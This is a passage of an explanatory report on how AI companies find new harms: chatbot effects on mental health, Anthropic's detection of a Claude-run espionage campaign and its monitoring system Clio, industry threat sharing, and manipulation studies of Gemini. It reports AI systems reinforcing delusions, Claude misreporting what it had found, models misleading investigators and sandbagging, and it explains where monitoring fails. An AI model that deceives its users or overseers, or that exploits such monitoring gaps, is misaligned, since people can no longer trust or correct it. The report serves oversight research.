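For this reason OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, its automated grader found that 92% of the updated GPT-5's answers complied with the company's definitions, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5. The company estimated that non-compliant answers in real use fell by 65% for mental health emergencies and suicide and by about 80% for emotional reliance, but it did not publish the rates from which they fell. OpenAI also uses these definitions to train the model, so a high score shows that the training worked as intended but would not reveal a kind of harm that the definitions overlook.

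### What the clinicians judged

Clinicians provided a partly separate check. OpenAI recruits them from its Global Physician Network, which then had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists with experience in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped by writing ideal answers, rating the models' answers or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers that the new GPT-5 and earlier models gave in difficult cases. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the area, which still left about half or more of them.

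The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI described as "fair". How good that is depends on how many answers they approved, because two people who each approved half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time, while two who each approved 80% at random would agree 68% of the time. Disagreement alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since strict and lenient clinicians presumably rated both models, but it does make any single percentage for "safe" answers rather imprecise.

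Most of these clinicians would easily meet the EU Code's indicative standards for domain expertise. Their training prepares them to recognise mania in a few paragraphs of text and to judge whether a reply might make it worse. It is less clear whether anyone has experience of how talking to a chatbot for three months affects a person, and clinicians cannot observe such effects by rating one answer at a time.

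In October 2025 Common Sense Media, an organisation concerned with children's use of media, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the New York Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition, but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards in long conversations, and OpenAI has reported over 95% reliability on its own set of difficult long conversations. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the earlier study also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though the model still responded poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots. Both tests date from 2025, so they do not cover OpenAI's later models.

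In November, Psychiatric Times (2025) accused OpenAI of neglecting transparent reporting and "systematic surveillance" of harmful effects. The company had begun to measure the problem by then, but only it could see the conversations and decide what to publish.

### Who sat on the council

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced an advisory body, described in its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). News reports listed eight members, and OpenAI's page now lists six. They include researchers in child development, psychology and computing, a specialist in digital treatments for depression and anxiety, and a former paediatrician who had led a health foundation. The page does not identify any of them as a ChatGPT user who had been through a crisis or as a bereaved relative.

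*OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, published about two months after the Raine family's lawsuit, criticised the council for lacking a suicide prevention expert. It also observed that OpenAI initially seemed more interested in discussing how ChatGPT could benefit people's mental health. OpenAI later announced a feature called Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rolls Out ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature as Safety Measure* (2026). The feature lets an adult user nominate somebody for ChatGPT to alert if the user discusses self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger. OpenAI did consult suicide prevention organisations, along with the American Psychological Association, on its design, and trained staff review each alert before it goes out.

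The questions a company asks its advisers matter as much as the advisers' qualifications. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI asked individual members which parental controls to build first and how to word a message telling parents that their child might be in distress. Their answers influenced the tone of those messages. OpenAI was consulting them on how to carry out a decision, which is useful but narrower than asking whether it should offer a product at all.

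OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations in an "adult mode" tested how much influence the council had on that larger question. Altman announced the plan in October 2025, and the company told the New York Times that it would ask the new council how erotica might affect users' well-being. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, all eight members warned against the plan, citing emotional dependence and the likelihood that children would get access. One warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach", but the company continued with the plan.

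OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan for an adult mode in ChatGPT in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from staff, investors and advisors. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* also reports that the age-checking system had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With 100 million users under 18 each week, that could mean some 12 million children. The council's advice was sound, but it is impossible to tell whether it would have stopped the project without objections from staff, who could resign, and investors, who could withdraw their money.

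### Involving people who have been harmed

Affected people may know things that clinicians don't, such as why they hid their thoughts from their families, or what kept them talking to a chatbot until four in the morning. A working draft from Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, advises developers to decide what kinds of expertise a project needs before inviting experts. It counts relevant lived experience as one kind, alongside knowledge of the subject and of AI ethics, and warns that how a problem is scoped can limit who seems relevant. For example, OpenAI will probably look for psychiatrists if it asks how a chatbot should reply to a suicidal message, but it has an obvious reason to ask families if it wants to know how a teenager came to trust a chatbot more than a parent.

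In March the organisation held a two-day workshop at OpenAI's office on how chatbots should respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* lists Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and several mental health institutions among the participants, as well as people who had experienced self-harm and suicidal thoughts. They discussed, for example, whether a chatbot should keep talking to somebody in crisis, and when it should do more than provide a helpline number. The organisation promised a lasting advisory group and three to five agreed practices. Such workshops can produce far richer information than a rating button, but they reach only people who have survived and are willing to talk.

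| Way of involving people | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and complaints | Thumbs-up data and the protests of April 2025 | People often like the conversations that harm them |
| Surveys and trials | OpenAI's study with MIT | Researchers choose the questions, and rare crises may not appear |
| Testing before release | The opt-in phase OpenAI promised in 2025 | Volunteers may be enthusiasts, and deliberately exposing vulnerable people would be unethical |
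| Workshops | Partnership on AI's meeting in March | Few people take part, and the organiser sets the agenda |
| Seats on a standing council | No publicly listed member from an affected family on OpenAI's council | The company can ignore the advice |

Giving a bereaved parent a seat on the council would be difficult while other parents were suing OpenAI. The parent might fear being used for publicity, and the company's lawyers would worry about what it disclosed. An independent organisation could run the consultation instead and publish what people told it. In its statement on the lawsuits, OpenAI says it works with mental health experts, clinicians and advocacy groups. Advocacy groups may speak for families, but OpenAI does not explain how it chose them or what they changed.

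Consulting advisers without giving them any influence can be worse than not consulting them, because it lets a company claim the approval of people whose advice it rejected. That would be harder if the company asked for advice before announcing a decision, let advisers raise subjects of their own, and published its reasons whenever it overruled them. For the highest-stakes features, advisers could also have the power to delay a release until the company has answered their objections. As far as the public record shows, the adult mode plan met none of these conditions. In its announcement, OpenAI is at least frank that the council's role is advisory and that the company makes the decisions.

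### Lawsuits as a source of information

Families who have no seat on a council can go to court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the complaints that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. The states mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims. A California court proceeding already combines many of the earlier private cases.

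One of the October complaints comes from the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. In LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they say their son first asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, and that over three months it led him on to nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. They say he asked it directly about ending his life on 30 March, and that it alerted nobody in the 23 days before his death. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

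No court has tested these allegations. If they are accurate, the conversations took place months after OpenAI reported its improvements, and most of them looked like philosophy homework. A detector that searches for explicit signs of suicidal intent might have caught the question on 30 March but missed the weeks leading up to it. The Stanford psychiatrists had found that GPT-5 could not detect this kind of slow pattern.

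Court cases have drawbacks as a way of finding new risks. Lawyers choose the cases they expect to win, and the complaint usually arrives months after the harm. A company defending itself also has reasons not to present a death as something to learn from. In the Raine case, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from the teenager's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A safety team would draw a different conclusion from the same facts, because it should plan for foreseeable misuse.

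A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, and plaintiffs can ask for changes that an adviser could only recommend. Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, alleges that GPT-4o validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ, although he had repeatedly mentioned his medication. The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions* reports that Lines wants a court to make ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm automatically. Clinicians might well object, because ending a conversation during a crisis could also be dangerous. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. The Habib family wants restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until somebody independent has verified that it is safe.

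## Company monitoring of use: the espionage campaign Anthropic found in 2025

OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis because it holds their conversations. Any developer that runs its model on its own servers has the same access, and can sometimes find a new kind of harm before a victim or a journalist does. In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uncovered an espionage campaign this way. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies.

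### What a developer can see

The most common monitoring tool is a classifier, a program that scores each request or answer for signs of a particular kind of misuse. Classifiers can check every conversation within moments, but someone must first decide what they should look for. They also tend to score one exchange at a time, so they can overlook misuse that a person spreads over many harmless-looking requests.

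Human investigators can look at more, including an account's activity over several weeks, the hours its owner works, and other accounts that behave the same way. An organisation under attack sees only what reaches its own network, and an outside researcher usually sees neither the account activity nor the network traffic. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, which it found through automated safeguards and investigations by its Threat Intelligence team. Like public incident counts, that figure depends partly on how hard people looked for misuse.

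Neither method is much help with a harm that nobody has defined, and staff cannot read millions of private conversations in the hope of noticing something odd. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system for this problem, called Clio, which works in four steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as its topic, language and length.
2. A program groups conversations with similar descriptions.
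3. Claude writes a title and a short summary for each group, under instructions to leave out private details.
4. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and arranges the rest into broader categories for analysts to browse.

Analysts therefore see topics and how common they are, but not the conversations. They do not have to decide beforehand what to look for, so a group of conversations with an unexpected title can be an early sign of a new risk. In one early use, Clio revealed a set of accounts sending similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, a pattern that broke the rules although no single conversation did.

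The privacy protection can hide a new harm, because the first cases are usually few. Suppose Clio keeps only groups with at least 500 users, and 40 people start asking for help with an unfamiliar kind of fraud. Their conversations would either be dropped with the other small groups or end up in a large one with a bland title such as "drafting business letters". Anthropic partly addressed this by letting a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts in safety investigations. However, Anthropic also left some customers out of the analysis because their contracts prevent it from keeping their data, so misuse by them would not appear.

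Anthropic later used Clio for its reports on how people use Claude at work. In early 2025 it extended the idea to versions of Claude that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can see what an account has been doing overall. This overall view is better suited to agents, which may take thousands of small steps that mean little individually.

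Anthropic also uses information from outside the conversations. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes using account metadata to trace networks of fraudulent accounts to the organisation behind them, and requiring some suspicious users to verify their identity.

### What Anthropic noticed

The main account of the espionage campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, about two months after the company detected the activity. Logan Graham gave the US Congress more detail in December, and the transcript is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what the company's models can do in areas such as hacking and biology.

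One of Anthropic's automated systems raised an alarm in mid-September, within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack activity, and staff began to investigate at once. They spent the next ten days working out how far the campaign reached, banning accounts as they found them. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

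A congressman asked Graham why detection had taken two weeks. One reason was that each piece of the activity looked harmless, and the misuse became clear only when investigators put the pieces together. The work also resembled that of legitimate security testers, who attack their clients' systems to find weaknesses. A classifier strict enough to stop the group at the first request would probably have stopped many testers too.

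The investigators had to judge what was happening and who was responsible. They linked the campaign to China through the group's network infrastructure, its choice of targets and its habits. The group kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese public holidays. Jacob Klein, who leads the Threat Intelligence team, said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

Anthropic notified the authorities and, "as appropriate", the organisations affected, so it is unclear whether it notified all 30. Graham said the company also shared technical details with partners, including other leading AI developers. Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began to build systems that give earlier warning of attacks that AI carries out largely by itself.

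The campaign was also the latest step in a trend that Anthropic had been able to watch, which Klein described in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In March 2025, hackers were copying text from chatbot conversations to help write malicious software or deceptive messages. After Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs programs, hackers used it to work faster. By September, one group was using it to carry out most of an operation. The earlier steps would have been hard to record in a public database, because few victims can tell whether an attacker used a chatbot.

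Anthropic was better placed to assess this risk than OpenAI was to assess chatbots' effects on mental health. People have investigated state-sponsored hacking for decades, so Anthropic could hire specialists who had done similar work. The unfamiliar part was judging how much the AI had contributed.

### How much of the work the AI did

Anthropic estimated from the speed, number and pattern of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six important decisions per operation. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator.

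The percentage depends on what counts as work. Anthropic gives two examples of how long Claude and a person each worked on a stage of the campaign. Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for 2 to 10 minutes in one stage, and two to six hours and 5 to 20 minutes in the other. Measured by time alone, Claude did between 86% and 99% of the work in these stages.

However, Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the operation was building the software that directed Claude, and people did that. If they spent 100 hours building it and ten hours supervising attacks in which Claude worked for 90 hours, Claude would have done 90% of the work on the attacks but only 45% of the work on the project. If the group reused the software for ten times as many attacks, Claude's share of the project would rise to 82%. The potential for reuse is a good reason to worry about the method even if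 the first campaign took a lot of human labour.

Claude's high share of the work also doesn't show how much extra harm it made possible. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asked whether the group might have broken into more organisations with conventional methods. Nobody can answer that from the published figures, because they include no comparison with a similar group working without AI. In 2026 Anthropic began to discuss this difference, which it calls uplift, in terms of the speed, scale and depth of an attacker's work.

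Evaluation was the least developed stage. Anthropic's usage rules determined what to do about the accounts, but the company did not compare the wider risk with any limit set beforehand. It justified continuing to release models that people can misuse this way by saying that the same abilities are crucial for defence. That may be a good reason to accept the risk, but Anthropic gave it only after the incident.

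### What outsiders could check

Investigators who publish a report on a hacking campaign usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Other organisations can search their own records for these traces to learn whether they were victims too (Murray, 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*). Anthropic's report included none, and Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said it contained nothing that defenders could act on.

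Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said readers still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the results were. These gaps directly affect the risk estimate because the 80% to 90% figure rests on logs that only Anthropic holds.

Anthropic's summary post first put the speed of the attack at thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". The full report had described the speed correctly, so the error looks like an editing mistake, but readers had no data with which to check either version.

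Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements, and did not want to make them public. Attackers can learn from a published list which of their tools investigators have recognised, but governments regularly publish such lists, including for Chinese espionage. Private sharing can protect the organisations that receive the indicators, but it does not let anyone else test Anthropic's conclusions.

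Anthropic had an interest in how people understood the case. It sells its models to cybersecurity companies, and Graham cited the campaign in Congress as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. These interests make outside verification more valuable, though neither makes the account false. Anthropic could let an independent investigator read the logs and publish conclusions without revealing sensitive details.

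Some researchers doubted that hackers could get such reliable work out of models that frustrated everybody else. That objection is weaker now that AI agents have carried out far more ambitious break-ins, including the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had seen state services, criminals and lone individuals working the same way as the 2025 attackers. That report does include sections for indicators of compromise. Microsoft had already published findings on part of the attackers' method in one of the report's cases, a Russian espionage operation.

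These later cases make the 2025 account more believable, but they are not direct evidence for it. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, now lists the campaign and attributes it to a "likely China nexus" group. The listing shows that specialists consider the case worth recording, but they may not have examined the logs.

### Passing findings between companies

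Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and a group that it bans may move to a competitor. In 2026 it watched staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, try to copy the hacking skills of the best-protected public Claude model. They gave up and turned to an older Claude model and a rival American one, because they thought those had weaker safeguards. A warning from one developer can therefore help another if it arrives quickly.

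The main arrangement for such warnings belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and the first to take part were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published in May, says that anything they share must fall into one of three categories:

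- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security, such as ways around its safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who is behind them;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

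Companies may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their monitoring or test their models. The Forum also designed the arrangement to protect intellectual property and to comply with competition law, which can restrict what rivals tell each other.

The espionage campaign would fit the first two categories, but it is not clear that Anthropic used this channel. Graham mentioned other developers "with whom we have threat-sharing agreements" and did not name the Forum. Many other new harms would not fit the categories well. If a developer had noticed in early 2025 that its chatbot was reinforcing some users' delusions, it would have had trouble fitting that observation into any of them. The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that the right specialists receive information they can use, but this means that reports of an unfamiliar harm may have no obvious recipient.

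The Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, usually voluntary, and runs in several directions, often before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority after an event that meets a set definition, generally because the law requires it. The Forum argues that near misses and early signs should mainly be shared through voluntary channels. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report.

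That argument is plausible and fits what Wei and Heim found in other industries. But the Forum speaks for companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in keeping the compulsory part small. If near misses stay in a private channel, they will not reach regulators and independent researchers, who might recognise a danger that the companies had dismissed. A regulator could receive anonymised summaries of near misses without using them to punish anyone, as aviation's voluntary schemes try to do.

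Little is public about how companies use the agreement. The Future of Life Institute, comparing developers' practices in late 2025, called the details of its implementation and use "unclear", and found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared such information with other companies. The Forum's May 2026 brief reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year, but gives no examples or figures. Outsiders cannot tell how many warnings the members exchanged or how long a warning takes to arrive.

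It is also uncertain how information about misuse would reach governments. At the hearing, a congressman asked Graham what the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency could see when people misused AI for hacking. Graham did not know, and said that industry needed ways to show them this misuse. Google's head of security engineering, Royal Hansen, wanted more information shared through the existing centres for particular industries, such as energy and health care. Those centres would reach likely victims, who are not included in an agreement among AI developers.

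### Models that nobody monitors

Companies can monitor how a model is used only if it runs on computers they control. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A cloud company that hosts an open model could monitor its customers. But when people run a copy on their own machines, the developer receives no logs and has no account to ban.

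This makes monitoring results harder to interpret. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting to stay hidden would probably have built its own system rather than use Claude. She suspected that this group wanted to be seen. Anthropic could catch the group only because it had chosen a monitored service. A fall in the number of banned accounts next year could mean that misuse had declined, or that more careful attackers had moved to unmonitored models.

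Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated an example of this gap in June 2026, when they showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) considered this more worrying than the OpenAI break-in and proposed independent incident reporting that would not rely on the original developer.

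Their proposal responds to New York's RAISE Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law places duties on developers of the most advanced models, identified by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds cannot account for agents, because the danger also depends on how independently an agent acts, which tools it can use and where people deploy it. They want reports from the whole supply chain, including companies that adapt a model or build products on it.

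Suppose a software company builds an invoice-paying agent on an open model that another firm has adapted. At one customer, the agent pays the same supplier 20 times. The customer gets its money back and reports a bug, but the model's developer doesn't hear about it. If the same fault appears in five other companies' products, each company will probably treat it as a problem with its own product. An independent body that received all six reports could connect them, but only if each report named the underlying model and described the failure in a comparable way. Matias and Zhang therefore call for common standards for reporting and analysing incidents.

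They also want strong rules on conflicts of interest, and they want to make reporting less burdensome because the New York law gives some companies a reason to avoid it. They argue that reinforcement learning, a widely used training method, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise the problem. An agent's explanation of why it paid an invoice 20 times might therefore be false.

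Independent reporting would probably work better for accidents than for deliberate attacks. The accountant who finds 20 payments has good reason to complain, but a hacker will not report misuse, and the victim may not know that the hacker used AI or which model it was. When attackers use open models, the first evidence will usually be in the victim's network, and investigators would have to recognise the work of an AI without the logs that Anthropic had.

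## Harmful manipulation: how companies decide whether a risk gets its own category

A developer that notices a possible new harm has to decide how much formal attention to give it. The largest developers mostly decide this in their safety frameworks, which are their published policies on severe risks. If a risk has its own category in the framework, the company normally writes scenarios for it, tests major new models for it, and holds back any model that crosses a limit until adequate safeguards are in place. Otherwise, other teams decide what, if anything, to do about the risk.

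OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made different decisions about whether AI's power to change people's minds should have its own risk category. OpenAI tracked persuasion from 2023, dropped it in April 2025, and listed a version of it again in May 2026. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025. Both companies could read the same research, so they differed mostly over what a category was for.

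### OpenAI's first list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; model autonomy; and persuasion. Each had four levels of risk. For persuasion, OpenAI defined the levels by comparing a model with human persuaders:

| Level | What the model's content is as persuasive as |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
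| Medium | Typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person |
| High | A "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place. In an experiment in the International AI Safety Report, AI-written text shifted opinions slightly more than human-written text, which would probably put a model at medium. Researchers have no obvious way to test for "high", because a national campaigner relies on followers, institutions and years of effort that they cannot reproduce in a trial.

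OpenAI said its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continuous process for finding "unknown unknowns". Aleksander Madry of OpenAI described these in a 2023 statement for the US Senate as risks "that we might not yet realize we should be tracking". Staff would follow research, watch for misuse and keep assessing whether the list needed a new category. As part of this process, OpenAI ran a public contest to identify less obvious ways of misusing AI, offering $25,000 in credits to each of up to ten winners. It also used the contest to recruit staff.

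### Five criteria, and persuasion dropped

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, replaced the 2023 version. Under it, the company tracks an ability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Three areas met these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

OpenAI put five more abilities into a new group called Research Categories. These do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and the company promised to develop scenarios and tests for them. They include nuclear and radiological threats, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test.

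OpenAI put persuasion in neither group. It explained that the framework covers severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It said persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not go through them one by one. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for standards and state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

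OpenAI said in its announcement that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, suggested in Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. Results on persuasion could no longer block a release under the framework.

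OpenAI also removed the section on unknown unknowns. It now reviews its categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information". This commits it to responding once somebody has recognised a risk, whereas in the 2023 version it had committed staff to looking for unrecognised risks.

### Google DeepMind adds a category

In September 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, its term for an ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. A model reaches the level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that the addition built on the company's research into how generative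 AI manipulates people.

There may also have been a legal reason. Two months earlier, the EU had published its Code of Practice, which requires signatories to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Google had signed the Code, but Flynn and colleagues did not mention it.

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) labels its manipulation level "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is so new. Google also expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse, and it treats both as reasons to avoid very costly measures against theft of the model. Under OpenAI's criteria, similar considerations count against tracking the risk at all.

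That version dates from April 2026 and introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which give an earlier warning and apply to harm that would be significant but not severe. So far Google has set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Google has set none for manipulation, although it may add more levels as its scenarios develop. An early warning would be especially useful for manipulation, because its severe form is hard to picture and smaller harms are easier to study in an experiment.

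### What 10,101 people did

Google DeepMind has run nine studies of manipulation by its Gemini 3 Pro model, with 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. It defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts, and distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which offers evidence that the person can examine.

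Participants first rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one option. For half of these participants, its instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics, and for the other half they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

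Everyone then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a $1 bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial pack. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

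| Subject | Results for Gemini compared with the cards |
|---|---|
| Finance | With or without manipulative instructions, it changed more people's views and got more of them to stake money |
| Public policy | With or without manipulative instructions, it changed more views and won more petition signatures, but had no clear effect on donations |
| Health | With manipulative instructions, it got more people to switch preference; without them, it was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference |

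The researchers also used a language model to count uses of eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. They had chosen the tactics after consulting independent experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when its instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet in the policy studies, Gemini was about equally effective at changing people's views under both sets of instructions.

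Some tactics may have backfired. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, while attacking other groups and sowing doubt about a person's surroundings were associated with larger ones. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. Still, a developer that counted only manipulative phrases would learn little about how much influence its model had.

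Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, for instance, they were more willing to act, although their existing views had strengthened less. A company that tested only Americans could easily misjudge the risk in other countries.

The researchers report effects as odds ratios, whose size depends on what they compare the model with. If the cards change the minds of 20 people in 100 and the model changes 33, the odds ratio is about 2. If better cards change 30 minds, the same model's ratio falls to about 1.15. This may have happened in the health studies, where the cards imitated reviews from focus groups and were unusually persuasive. Gemini's strong result in finance may have come from people understanding the funds better after discussing them, rather than from manipulation.

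The studies could not show severe harm because causing it would be unethical. They also left out long relationships with a chatbot, vulnerable people, and voice and video. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a summary of the work, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. According to King, Google bases its tests of new models on these methods and is looking for ethical ways to study higher-stakes subjects, such as deeply held beliefs.

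### Manipulation against the five criteria

These results can be used to check manipulation against each of OpenAI's criteria in turn. The first is that the risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the model's ability to a severe harm. Suppose that during an epidemic a popular chatbot talks people out of being vaccinated. If refusing the vaccine raises a person's risk of dying by 1 in 1,000, the chatbot would have to dissuade two million people to cause 2,000 deaths. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so manipulation seems to meet this criterion.

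Manipulation does worse on measurability. OpenAI requires tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", but Google's studies measure small changes of mind over a few minutes. Nobody knows what odds ratio in such a study would correspond to two million people refusing a vaccine. The results also varied so much by subject and country that no single score could represent the overall risk. For now, manipulation probably fails this criterion, although a company could reasonably expect the tests to improve.

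Whether the harm counts as severe depends on how it is measured. The vaccine scenario would cause thousands of deaths. A fraud that took $500 from each victim would need 400 million victims to reach $200 billion. If manipulation changed the result of an election, the damage might be enormous but impossible to measure in deaths or dollars. OpenAI's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk also referred to deaths, serious harm and hundreds of billions of dollars, but at the time the company accepted a threat to elections as a reason to track persuasion.

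An outcome is net new only if the same kind of actor could not have achieved it at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021. Propaganda and fraud are ancient, but personal conversations with a million people used to be expensive. At ten minutes each, they would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 people working full time for a year, and cost $2.5 million at $15 an hour. In 2021 a government could have afforded this but a small extremist group probably could not, so only the risk from the group is new.

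The last criterion is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. This seems the hardest criterion for manipulation to meet, because beliefs usually change gradually, and friends, journalists and officials can argue back. But a death caused by refusing a vaccine is irreversible, and countries rarely rerun an election that manipulation has influenced.

On a strict reading, manipulation fails at least one criterion and perhaps two, so OpenAI had a defensible case for not tracking it. The last criterion is sensible because a company can watch for a slow harm after release and respond, which makes expensive tests beforehand less important. But this only justifies choosing a different method, because a slow harm can still be severe.

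It is harder to justify leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories, which exist for risks that fail the criteria. OpenAI put nuclear threats there partly because nobody can fully study them without access to classified information. Persuasion was similarly hard to measure and much easier to research. OpenAI said it would keep studying its models' persuasive abilities, but outside the framework and without the promises it made for the Research Categories.

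### Why manipulation came back

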